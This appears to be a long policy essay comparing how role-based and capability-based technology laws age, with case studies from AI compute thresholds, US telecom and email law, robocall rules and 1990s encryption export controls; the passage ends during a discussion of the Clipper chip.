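# Do role-based AI rules age better than capability-based ones?

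## The two kinds of rule and how to tell whether one has aged

Every law on artificial intelligence needs a condition that determines what it covers, and lawmakers have often used one of two kinds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products) if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. European and British data-protection law gives people special protections when a machine makes an important decision about them and no human meaningfully takes part. Applying the AI Act's threshold means counting computation, whereas the data-protection rule requires finding out who really made the decision.

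Lawmakers wrote both conditions while the technology was changing. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, the count no longer identifies the models lawmakers had in mind. If a reviewer clicks "approve" on every case the machine sends, a human takes part only formally, and it is hard to say whether the protections apply. The problem is older than AI. Governments faced it when they regulated telephone networks, encryption software, exports of fast computers, drones and self-driving cars, and some of those rules went out of date within a few years.

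### Triggers and duties

A capability-based rule applies to a system based on a technical feature, such as its training computation, encryption key length, weight, model type or modality (whether it produces text, images or sound). Some people call these rules feature-based, which is arguably more accurate because weight, for example, is not really a capability. A role-based rule depends on who holds authority over a decision, such as a human reviewer, a pilot or a commander. A company-based rule depends on facts about the firm, such as its revenue or research spending, and continues to apply to that firm whatever it builds next. Many laws fit none of these categories. For example, a speed limit depends on conduct, and much of the AI Act depends on what people use a system for.

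It helps to separate a rule's trigger, the condition that decides whether it applies, from the duty it imposes. One law can have a technical trigger and a role-based duty. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) mentions elevator regulations, some still in force, that require building owners to have or accommodate a human operator in each elevator. The trigger has held up because people still know what an elevator is, but the duty became outdated once passengers could press the buttons themselves. A legislature could also combine a role-based trigger with a technical duty, in a rule that applies whenever no human takes part in a decision and requires the firm to measure its software's error rate. So there may be no single answer to whether a given AI law is role-based or capability-based, or to whether it has aged.

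Capability-based triggers also vary a lot, as an example from the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) shows. Suppose a law requires every vehicle on sale to have anti-lock brakes. The lawmaker wants cars to stop quickly in the wet, and anti-lock brakes usually achieve that. But this bans the sale of cars that use a rival system instead, even if they stop just as fast. So the lawmaker rewrites the law to require the result instead of the part. From a given speed, on a road under a given depth of water, a car must stop within a given distance.

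Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is like the requirement for anti-lock brakes. It is an input proxy, something that goes into a system and tends to come with the property lawmakers worry about. A model's score on a test of, for example, whether it can break into a computer network is a measured capability, like the stopping distance. Rules based on either are capability-based, but they go wrong for different reasons. A proxy fails when the link between input and result weakens, and Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, doubt that compute was ever a reliable proxy for the harms that motivate AI bills. A measurement doesn't depend on that link, but somebody has to design and run the test, and a developer can't know the score before the model exists, whereas it can work out the planned compute in advance.

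Even a stopping-distance rule can become outdated. Bennett Moses imagines a car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The car would be illegal even though it served the lawmaker's real purpose of saving lives. Lawmakers could make the rule more general, first by banning harmful collisions and then by requiring everyone to act so as to preserve human life. No invention would make that last rule outdated, but it would give car makers no guidance.

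### Technology neutrality and its critics

Replacing the brake requirement with a stopping distance is an example of technology neutrality, the principle that law should regulate uses and effects without naming a particular technology. American copyright law applies the principle by covering copies made "by any method now known or later developed". The EU wrote it into its telecommunications framework in 2002. According to *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, a study of the AI Act, the European institutions treated neutrality as roughly synonymous with durability when they drafted that law.

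Reed (2007) complained in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people who recommend technology neutrality use the term in several divergent senses. Bennett Moses distinguishes two. A neutral law might be fair between technologies that compete today, as a required stopping distance is fair between brands of brake. Or it might keep working as technology changes, because it names nothing that can go out of date. The second sense is the one that matters for ageing, and it is considerably harder to achieve.

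The most forceful recent case for it is *Law Proofing the Future*, in which the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that general law on injury, contract and fraud already covers new inventions, while special statutes are brittle and protect established companies. Writing with Kevin Frazier, he gives the example of defamation. Liability for a false and damaging statement never depended on a human having written the words, so courts can extend it to a chatbot's output without a new statute. This is a good example but a favourable one, because defamation law happened to contain no assumption about human authors. Copyright law did assume a human author, and Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts have struggled to apply its deliberately open wording to works that people make with AI.

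When a technology-neutral law fails, a hidden assumption is often the cause. An old doctrine gave a landowner the air above a plot "up to the heavens". It named no technology, but it assumed that nobody could make practical use of the air, and American courts rejected it when aeroplanes arrived. Crootof and Ard give the modern example of laws that make truckers stop for rest. These apply to trucks of every kind, yet they assume a driver who needs sleep, so a self-driving truck would have to stop even though nobody needed the rest. Role-based rules can fail in the same way. They usually name no technology, so they look neutral, but a word like "driver" or "pilot" can carry as many assumptions about machinery as a number can.

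Critics also object that neutral wording is vague. Crootof and Ard note that people differ wildly over what keeping all weapons under "meaningful human control" requires, though the phrase may let governments reach some agreement on autonomous weapons. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats this as a trade-off between how long a law lasts and how much legal certainty it gives. He argues that legislation should be abstract enough to last but clear enough that people can tell what it requires of them. He favours putting abstract provisions in the statute and concrete ones in lower-level rules, and evaluating the mixture periodically.

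When a legislature writes a neutral rule instead of a specific one, it leaves more of the decisions to regulators, prosecutors, judges and often the regulated companies themselves, which get to propose the first interpretation. The American statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post was meant to protect speech, but Airbnb has invoked it against restrictions on short-term rentals.

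Some critics also don't accept that a short life is a defect in a law. Paul Ohm, whose argument Crootof and Ard take up, points out that a law about telephones stops mattering when people move to the internet, so it expires without anyone having to guess the date. That may be the best thing about the law if lawmakers knew little when they wrote it. A law also sometimes has to be specific to achieve a neutral result, as *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law* (2013) argues for cases where a particular design threatens the substance of a human right. The AI Act, for example, would have dated badly if its drafters had not broken with neutrality and added a chapter on general-purpose models.

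### Rules and standards

The compute threshold and the data-protection rule also differ in precision, which is separate from the distinction between roles and capabilities. The threshold is a number, while the data-protection rule depends on the word "meaningfully". Lawyers call a precise command, such as "do not exceed 50 miles an hour", a rule, and an open one, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a standard.

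*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic account. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards, when they judge what someone did. Rules therefore cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and apply, because each person has to predict what a court would decide and each court has to work it out. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. Changing technology adds to the cost of rules, because lawmakers have to revise them each time they go out of date, whereas a court applying a standard can use current facts. But when technology changes quickly, it is also harder for people to predict how a court will apply a standard.

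Rules can be technology-neutral and standards can be technology-specific, as Crootof and Ard show with two local noise laws. One requires people who use leaf blowers to be courteous and take reasonable steps to limit the nuisance, which is a standard about one machine. The other bans noise above 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., which is a precise rule that doesn't single out any machine. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, likewise separates how detailed a law is from when somebody supplies the detail.

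A role-based rule can be precise, like "two qualified pilots in the cockpit", and a capability-based rule can be vague, like "models with dangerous capabilities". This complicates comparing the 10^25 threshold with the data-protection rule. If the data-protection rule lasts longer, the reason might be that it concerns who decides. It might equally be that "meaningfully" can be stretched and 10^25 cannot, in which case a vaguely worded capability-based rule would have lasted just as well.

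*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop systems safely. Regulators should then watch closely how companies comply, build up their own expertise, and move towards specific rules later. Specific rules are more certain and easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper states its assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that developers know better than regulators which safety practices work. Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who disputes the assumptions might want more rules from the start. Their proposal mainly concerns duties, however. Triggers are harder to leave open, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to it before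 it can consider what "safely" requires.

### How technology unsettles a law

Bennett Moses sorts the meanings of "the law has fallen behind" into four kinds, and only some of them involve a law getting old.

A technology may create a need for new law. Nobody needed a railway statute before there were railways, so its absence was not a defect in earlier law. A technology may also make existing law uncertain. Before in vitro fertilisation, and leaving adoption aside, the woman who bore a child was always its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two different women, and a rule giving custody to "the mother" became ambiguous. "Mother" is clearly a role, and no drafter in 1800 could have foreseen the difficulty.

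A law may also become over-inclusive, covering things lawmakers never meant it to cover, or under-inclusive, missing things they did mean it to cover. A ban on vehicles in a park, meant to preserve peace and quiet, would keep out a silent, harmless car and perhaps let in a noisy one that hovers above the grass. The old American rule that let businesses use their records as evidence in court became under-inclusive. It required the original entry, but a computer that constantly updates its files has no original entry, so good records fell outside the rule until courts altered it.

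Finally, a law may be obsolete because the conduct it regulates has moved elsewhere. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, which then meant digital tape, but the law covered almost none of the copying people later did over the internet. A law may also be obsolete because the reason for it has gone, or because enforcing it has become hopeless, as with bans on drugs in sport once athletes can get drugs that no test detects.

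### Four tests of ageing

Ageing, then, is the loss of a rule's fit or meaning because technology changed. Four tests bring it out: coverage, meaning, upkeep and checkability.

Coverage is whether the rule still catches what lawmakers wrote it for and little else. Judging this requires knowing their purpose, which can be hard because a legislature may have had several purposes or a compromise between them. It also requires knowing how well the rule fit when it passed. Nearly every precise rule starts out a bit too wide and a bit too narrow because its drafters gave up some accuracy for clarity, so only the misfit that technology adds later counts as ageing. Dickinson and Frazier claim that compute thresholds in state AI bills go wrong in this way because drafters aimed them at the very largest models, and many more models than they intended have crossed the line or soon will.

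Meaning is whether people can still apply the rule's key words. If "meaningful" was vague on the first day and is just as vague ten years later, it may be a bad word but it hasn't aged. Bennett Moses draws on two philosophers to make a similar distinction. H. L. A. Hart worried about cases like whether roller skates are "vehicles", which a careful drafter can settle in a definition. Friedrich Waismann worried about the problem that causes ageing, which is that something can always turn up that no drafter foresaw. Numbers do very well on this test. A threshold of 10^25 operations could stay perfectly clear long after it had stopped covering the right models, but that would be a problem of coverage.

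Upkeep is how often somebody had to amend or reinterpret the rule to keep it working. Reinterpretation has to count because a statute can need a lot of upkeep even if its text never changes, and open standards would otherwise look easier to maintain than they are. Courts in effect amended the business records rule when they admitted computer printouts, and a regulator does the same when it reissues its guidance on what "meaningful" means every other year.

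But a low count could mean either that the rule needed no attention or that nobody was able to give it any. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), the law professor Thibault Schrepel reviewed eight digital laws that the EU passed between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act. He found that only the European Commission can start a revision of any of them, and that six make reviews optional with phrases such as "where appropriate". Review cycles, where they exist, typically run to three or five years. A number in such a law might go unchanged for a long time and be wrong for most of it. An agency with technical staff can usually update a rule faster than a legislature, so a precise rule that an agency can change may fit better over time than a looser one in a statute.

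Checkability is whether an outsider, such as a regulator, a court or an affected person, can verify that the rule applies. A company's revenue is in its audited accounts. Training compute leaves traces in chips, electricity and time, though the developer holds the best records. Human involvement is harder to check, because a signed file looks the same whether the reviewer weighed the case or rubber-stamped it, that is, formally approved a machine's output without weighing it. As with the other tests, difficulty that was there from the start is not ageing. A rule has aged on this test if a fact it depends on was once easy to establish and no longer is. For example, one could once establish whether a human was flying an aeroplane by looking in the cockpit.

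A rule can do well on one test and badly on another, and there is no sensible way to combine the results into a single score. Someone who mainly fears that dangerous systems will escape regulation will care most about coverage. A company trying to comply will accept a rule that fits somewhat less well if it can apply the wording.

### Ageing and political repeal

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers to report to the government on models above a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The capability-based rule lasted less than fifteen months, but its revocation alone doesn't show that the technical trigger failed.

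The executive order's revocation does not show that its capability-based trigger had aged. Schuett and colleagues observed in 2024 that the reporting duties applied to systems more advanced than any in existence. Developers had hardly begun to build general models large enough for the order to cover, so technology had not had time to overtake it. The order was revoked after a new president took office. As Crootof and Ard note, presidents can make and unmake executive orders on their own, which makes them an easily reversible form of law. A role-based order would have been just as easy to revoke.

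Bennett Moses distinguishes changes in what people can do from changes in what they think is right. Railway law could be written only after railways were invented. The laws that subordinated African-Americans were never justified, and their abolition was not a response to new technology. A repeal that follows a change of government or opinion is the second kind of change, so it is not evidence of how well the rule fitted the technology.

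A rule's survival is also weak evidence that it has aged well. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 held submarines to the same rules as surface warships, so a submarine had to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. A submarine has no room for these people and cannot easily escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War. It technically still binds the states that signed, although it failed on coverage almost at once.

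It is hard to tell whether a rule has aged when a government cites outdated technology as its reason for dropping a rule it disliked anyway. The stated reason doesn't settle the question, but one can apply the four tests as of the day before the repeal. If the rule still covered the right things, in words people could apply, without undue burden and in a way outsiders could check, it had not aged. If it was already failing, it had aged, and politics only affected when the repeal happened. Amendments need the same care. Raising a threshold is upkeep when the reason is that ordinary models have outgrown it, but not when the reason is that an industry lobbied for relief. The two can look identical in the statute book, and in some cases both reasons apply.

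## Telecom law and its service categories

Between 2015 and 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, changed its position three times on whether broadband providers legally count as a kind of telephone company. Congress did not change the legal definitions in that time. New technology had made them hard to apply, and the appointees of three presidents disagreed about how to interpret them.

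### Telecommunications or information

The definitions date from the Telecommunications Act of 1996. *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on the latest FCC order, contains a useful history of them. A company offers a "telecommunications service" if it sells transmission to the public, carrying whatever information the user chooses between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". It offers an "information service" if it sells a capability for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information over telecommunications. Congress adapted both from a distinction the FCC had drawn in 1980 between "basic" service, like an ordinary phone line, and "enhanced" service, where a computer does something with the data.

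Anyone who sells a telecommunications service is a common carrier, a legal category that also includes railways. Common carriers must charge reasonable and non-discriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to their networks and pay into a fund that supports universal service. Sellers of information services have none of these duties. The FCC wanted to stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing particular websites, a policy called net neutrality. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers.

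Telecom law's trigger is capability-based, since it depends on what the service does with data. It is also technology-neutral, because Congress defined a telecommunications service "regardless of the facilities used". The law therefore treats copper wire, cable and radio the same.

In the 1990s the two labels fitted the market well. More than 90% of online households connected by dialling a phone number. The phone company carried the call, and a separate company, which typically owned no lines, connected the caller to the internet. In 1998 the FCC classed internet access as an information service and the phone companies' new high-speed lines as a telecommunications service, and no commenter disagreed with the second decision. Then cable companies began selling the line and the internet access as one product. The FCC decided in 2002 that the whole bundle was an information service, and the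 Supreme Court upheld this in *Brand X* (2005). The majority thought the word "offering" was ambiguous and deferred to the agency under the *Chevron* doctrine, without claiming that the agency's reading was the best one. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that says it doesn't offer delivery but will bring the pizza to your house.

Because courts deferred to the FCC, the label could change whenever control of the agency did. In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and imposed net neutrality. In December 2017, under President Trump, it voted to reverse that decision. The Washington court upheld both orders, although they contradicted each other. President Biden's FCC restored the 2015 position in 2024, but that June the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so judges had to determine the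 best reading of the statute themselves. The Sixth Circuit suspended the new order in August and set it aside in January 2025.

The judges relied on the phrase "offering of a capability". A broadband provider lets customers retrieve films from Netflix's servers, so its service counts as an information service even if the provider stores and processes nothing itself. The FCC objected that a telephone also lets people retrieve information, by asking a friend for it, so this reading would absurdly mean that telephone service is not a telecommunications service. The court answered that a caller creates information by speaking and the phone company carries it, whereas a website's data already exists on a computer. Voicemail does involve stored data, but the court treated it as an extra that doesn't change what the phone company mainly sells. This answer is coherent, but it leaves little in the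 telecommunications category besides phone calls and bare transmission lines.

Mobile broadband raised a separate problem. Under a 1993 amendment, a mobile company is a common carrier if its service connects with "the public switched network", a term Congress let the FCC define by regulation. In 2015 the FCC expanded its definition, which had covered only ten-digit telephone numbers, to include internet addresses. The Sixth Circuit held that it couldn't, because Congress had written "the" network, in the singular, and in 1993 that meant the telephone system. Congress had given the FCC a way to update the rule, but the court found that it did not extend to the internet, a major change in telecoms since the rule passed.

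Technology made broadband's classification uncertain, and politics determined which way each FCC resolved the uncertainty. The reversals followed elections, and nothing about cable modems changed between 2015 and 2017 that could explain them. Chief Judge Sutton of the Sixth Circuit noted that broadband providers had been outside common carriage for all but three of the previous 28 years. The fight after 2015 can fairly be described as political rather than a case of ageing, since Congress never legislated on net neutrality and the FCC tried to extract it from a provision about something else. That account works less well for 2002, when the agency had to classify a product that straddled two categories, a question on which the nine justices could not agree. The January 2025 ruling ended the federal reversals, though state net neutrality laws remain in effect, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth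 Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes.

### Email in 1986

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 never attracted that sort of partisan fight, but technology overtook it more thoroughly. *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* (Kerr, 2004) explains that Congress wanted the Act to fill a gap in Fourth Amendment protection. The Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search a home, but email sits on a company's computer, and the Supreme Court had held that people lose this protection for information they hand to a third party.

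Congress covered two kinds of provider because people used computer networks for two things in 1986. An "electronic communication service" carried messages and kept temporary copies pending delivery. A "remote computing service" stored files or processed data for its customers, who, before spreadsheet programs existed, often paid to do simple arithmetic on someone else's computer. Kerr describes this as "freezing into the law the understandings of computer network use as of 1986". Both labels depend on a technical function, although they sound like roles.

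An email's legal protection depended on its age and whether the user had retrieved it. The government needed a warrant for an unopened email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less (Lee and Marsh, 2011, *Sixth Circuit Requires Warrants for Production of All Stored Electronic Communications*). For an older email, or one the user had already retrieved, it needed only a subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause.

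The 180-day line came from the law of abandoned property. McCutcheon (2024), in *Impractical and Unconstitutional*, gives the example of mail that lies unopened at the post office for over a year, which its owner presumably doesn't want. The same assumption was tolerable for email when storage was expensive and providers normally kept a message only until its recipient collected it. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage, and people got used to leaving everything on the server for years. The time a message has spent in storage therefore no longer shows whether its owner still cares about it.

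In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a dietary supplement seller's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their email, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain emails without a warrant. Prosecutors could still use the emails because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith. The ruling was binding in only four states, but large providers soon demanded warrants everywhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cloud Computing*, courts have generally required a warrant for the contents of electronic communications.

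The 180-day clause is still in the statute. The Justice Department has conceded that the clause has no principled basis and recommended removing it. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for a bill requiring warrants, but the Senate never took it up. On this point, a law that Congress passed to give people more privacy than the Constitution did now gives them less than courts require. Even so, Kerr thought in 2004 that the Act as a whole worked reasonably effectively. It also limited what providers could hand over voluntarily, which the Fourth Amendment doesn't do for private companies. But Kerr recommended that Congress drop both provider categories, which had mostly confused people.

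### Robocalls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 offers a closer comparison, because Congress made one provision depend on both the caller's technology and the called person's consent. A caller needs the "prior express consent" of the person called before phoning a mobile with either an "automatic telephone dialing system" or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Damages are $500 per illegal call, or $1,500 if wilful, so companies have good reason to litigate the wording.

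Congress defined an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Telemarketers at the time called numbers at random or in order, which tied up emergency lines and could occupy every line in an office at once. Later, companies built databases of real people's numbers and had software dial them, which was more profitable and needed no generator. The FCC tried to keep up by reading the definition broadly. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected its latest reading, partly because it seemed to make every smartphone an autodialer.

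The Supreme Court settled what counts as an autodialer in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but the company kept texting him warnings about logins to one because his number was in its database. The justices agreed unanimously that equipment isn't an autodialer unless it uses a random or sequential number generator, so the autodialer provision didn't cover the texts. Duguid had warned that this reading would lead to a flood of robocalls, and the Court replied that his quarrel was with Congress. NCLC's *Best Practices in Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment*, a guide from the National Consumer Law Center for lawyers who bring these cases, concedes that the provision now applies far less to text messages. Neither reading fitted well, because by 2021 the definition could cover either almost no modern dialling equipment or nearly every phone in the country.

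The 1991 law's other trigger, an "artificial" voice, did much better because it also covered voice cloning, which didn't exist at the time. In January 2024 New Hampshire voters received robocalls imitating President Biden's voice. In February the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the law, as Cooley's *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024) reports. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FCC explained that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, and that the law has no exception for technology that claims to be equivalent to a live agent.

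The FCC brought AI voices under the consent requirement by interpreting "artificial", which describes a technical feature. Consent is role-based in a loose sense, since the person called has the authority to permit the call, but the FCC didn't have to reinterpret it. The requirement applied automatically once AI voices counted as artificial, so its success where the autodialer definition failed doesn't show that role-based rules age better than capability-based ones. It is fairer to compare the two triggers. The autodialer definition named a component that callers could stop using, while "artificial" was general enough to cover anything that replaces a human speaker, so a caller can avoid it only by hiring people to talk.

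A person's permission clearly still matters, but changes to the consent rules and faked web forms have made it harder to establish whether the person gave it. In 2012 the FCC required written consent for automated telemarketing calls, and counted website forms, text messages and voice recordings as writing. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* (2026) the Fifth Circuit struck this down, using a 1990 law dictionary to conclude that spoken consent is enough. People could long withdraw consent by any reasonable method, but Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) describes an order, in force since November 25, that lets callers choose one method and ignore requests made any other way. NCLC also warns that companies' proof of consent can be false, because a marketer paid per lead can have bots or "human click farms" copy someone's details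 into a form on a website the person has never visited.

### After *McLaughlin*

Much of this law depended on courts following the FCC. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that the agency's interpretations of the 1991 Act do not bind district courts, as Steptoe's *The Supreme Court Makes Clear That District Courts Are Not Bound* (2025) explains. The ruling first seriously weakened the Act's coverage of text messages. Nobody had sent one when Congress passed the Act, but the FCC had treated texts as calls since 2003, and courts had accepted this.

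Appeals courts have since reached different results on texts. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that a text is a "call" under the provision on autodialers and artificial voices. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026) notes that the court also held that a texted video with a recorded voice isn't a recorded-voice call if the recipient has to press play. In July the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that people who receive unwanted texts can't sue under the separate do-not-call provision, which allows suits over a "telephone call".

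Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Steidinger*. A 1991 dictionary defined a telephone as an instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance, and a text reproduces no sound. Neighbouring provisions refer to a "telephone call or message", which suggests that Congress thought calls and messages were different things. *Should Text Messages be Considered "Calls" Under the TCPA?* (Sandy, 2026) reports that the court rejected the plaintiffs' "march of technology" argument, which was that protection would become useless as technology moved on. The court accepted that an old term can have new applications, but did not think texts were one.

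NCLC's best reply is that the 1991 Act restricts "any call" to a pager, and pagers received letters and numbers, so Congress evidently didn't think a call had to carry a voice. This is persuasive about "call" but less so about "telephone call", a distinction that *Steidinger* relies on and NCLC calls spurious. Either way, the term kept its coverage for two decades because an agency kept reinterpreting it, and it became vulnerable once the agency's interpretation stopped binding the courts.

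The AI-voice ruling is exposed to the same risk, since district courts can now decide for themselves what "artificial" means. It is probably safer, though, because a judge would have trouble finding a 1991 dictionary definition of "artificial" that excludes a synthetic voice. A class action filed in Texas in July 2026 may soon test the ruling. It accuses several law firms of soliciting clients with AI-generated calls, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*.

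### The European framework

The EU avoided most of the American trouble over broadband by drawing its categories differently. Its 2002 framework directive had one broad category, the "electronic communications service", meaning a paid service that wholly or mainly conveys signals over a network. The category applied to any type of network and explicitly included internet access but not web content. Services in it also faced lighter obligations than common carriers did in the US. National regulators reserved the heavy duties for companies with significant market power, left emerging markets mostly alone and expected to withdraw as competition grew. In 2015, the EU introduced net neutrality through a regulation on internet access, without having to reclassify providers.

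Services that ran over other companies' networks strained the framework, because the 2002 definition assumed that whoever offers people a way to communicate also carries the signals. In June 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Skype's paid service for calling ordinary phone numbers was an electronic communications service, because Skype took responsibility for getting the call onto the telephone network. That month it also ruled that Gmail was not, because the open internet carried its signals. Yet Gmail had replaced email services that the 2002 rules did cover, and users would hardly have noticed a difference.

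The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 replaced the 2002 framework and added a category of "interpersonal communications services", defined by what people use a service for, regardless of who carries the signals. The 2002 definition had lasted about sixteen years, which is decent for telecoms, though the framework went through a major round of amendments in 2009. The commitment to technological neutrality also weakened, since the 2018 Code promotes "very high capacity networks", which it defines as optical fibre or any network that performs as well.

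Some of Europe's stability probably comes from its institutions rather than its drafting. The EU has no equivalent of a US agency whose majority changes with the presidency and which can reverse a classification by a vote. If the United States had copied the 2002 definition, internet access would have been in the regulated category from the start, but American regulators might well have fought over which duties to apply.

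### The four tests

The number-generator definition and the 180-day line had the worst coverage. The definition became too narrow when callers stopped using generators. The 180-day line became too broad because users stopped deleting email, so the weaker protection for old messages applied to mail that nobody had abandoned. Both were proxies that had become less closely linked to the problem. The EU's definition and "artificial voice" lasted longer because they described the activity itself, though even "conveying signals" turned out to contain an assumption about who conveys them.

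The ranking is different for clarity of meaning. "One hundred and eighty days" is as clear now as it was in 1986, while appeals courts have spent years interpreting "offering", "telephone call" and "the public switched network". The autodialer definition was also hard to read, but the problem was grammatical and had been there since 1991. It was unclear whether the generator had to be used to store phone numbers or only to produce them.

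Congress has never removed the 180-day clause, but judges, prosecutors and email companies all had to work around it. The consent requirement also remains in the statute, and the FCC is still issuing orders about how people give and withdraw consent. Broadband's classification has taken the most upkeep, mostly to change it and then change it back.

The "artificial voice" trigger still covers the calls that Congress would have wanted it to, but it has become harder for the people it protects to check. In 1991, anyone who answered the phone could hear that a recording or a synthesiser was talking. A good voice clone sounds like a person, so people can no longer tell by listening whether the trigger applies. The age of an email, by contrast, is in the provider's records.

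## Encryption export controls and key recovery

Until the end of 1996, the United States classed most encryption products as munitions. An American company could sell any encryption at home, but it needed a State Department licence under arms export law to sell a strong product abroad. Officials sorted products by a technical feature, the length of the encryption key. They also tried to set up a system of spare keys, which depended on who held the copies and who could demand them.

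Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a string of binary digits (bits). An eavesdropper can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the government wanted export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to give it a way to watch and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run, so a limit that worked for only a few years could still have served its purpose. The limits also affected Americans because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains, most companies didn't want to make one product for export and another for home.

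### From 40 bits to any length

In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade association that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's easier export regime if they used either of two named ciphers with a 40-bit key. The National Research Council reported further conditions. Public-key methods, which let strangers agree on a secret key over an open network, could use numbers of at most 512 bits. These methods need much longer numbers than ordinary ciphers for the same strength. To check a product, the State Department sent the vendor test data and a key, and the vendor had to return the correctly encrypted result. The department published these details only in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

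In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 university workstations. At that rate a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years.

The Clinton administration had raised the limit a few weeks earlier, when it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) let companies export products that used DES, the federal government's 56-bit encryption standard since 1977. In return, exporters had to file a plan to develop products with key recovery, in which a third party holds a spare key. They had to show progress every six months to keep the permission, which would end on December 31, 1998.

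DES did not last that long. In 1997 volunteers pooling their computers over the internet took several months to break a DES message. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. The following January the same machine, helped by nearly 100,000 PCs, needed 22 hours and 15 minutes. (The Congressional Research Service treats these two breaks as one.) If a 40-bit key took as long to test as a DES key, the machine alone could have found one in about three seconds.

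In September 1998, two months after the foundation's demonstration, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products to nearly every country after a one-time technical review, without promising to develop key recovery. Industry groups approved but pointed out that 56 bits was already too weak. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export products of any key length, after a review, to individuals and private firms in all but seven countries, which the US accused of supporting terrorism.

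Faster computers were only part of the reason for the retreat. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The American rules covered source code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. In 1998 Network Associates, which owned the 128-bit program PGP, announced that a Swiss company had developed its own version of the program from a published book. A Dutch firm then sold that version under the PGP name.

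Politics mattered too. Software companies lobbied hard, and a House bill to loosen the controls attracted 257 co-sponsors, more than half the chamber. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the export rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. But a change of government can't explain this reversal, as it can the FCC's on broadband, because the Clinton administration wrote both the 1996 and 2000 rules. The limit was clearly outdated by the time the administration dropped it, though lobbying probably affected the timing.

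### Who holds the spare key

The same administration was also trying to make key length irrelevant. If investigators with a court order could get the key from whoever held a copy, they wouldn't need to search for it, so its length wouldn't matter. In principle, faster computers can't make a rule like that outdated.

The government's first attempt was the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury, so that neither could listen in alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of the temporary key for that call. Investigators with legal authority to tap the line could collect both halves of the permanent key and combine them to unlock the temporary one.

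The administration adopted the chip for sensitive but unclassified government calls and hoped that industry would follow voluntarily. Industry refused, mainly because government agencies would hold the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could also defeat the design by sending fake access data in place of the real data. The receiving chip tested this data with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user who tried random values would find one that passed after about 65,536 attempts. The call would then go through encrypted, and the agencies could not decrypt it with their copies of the key.

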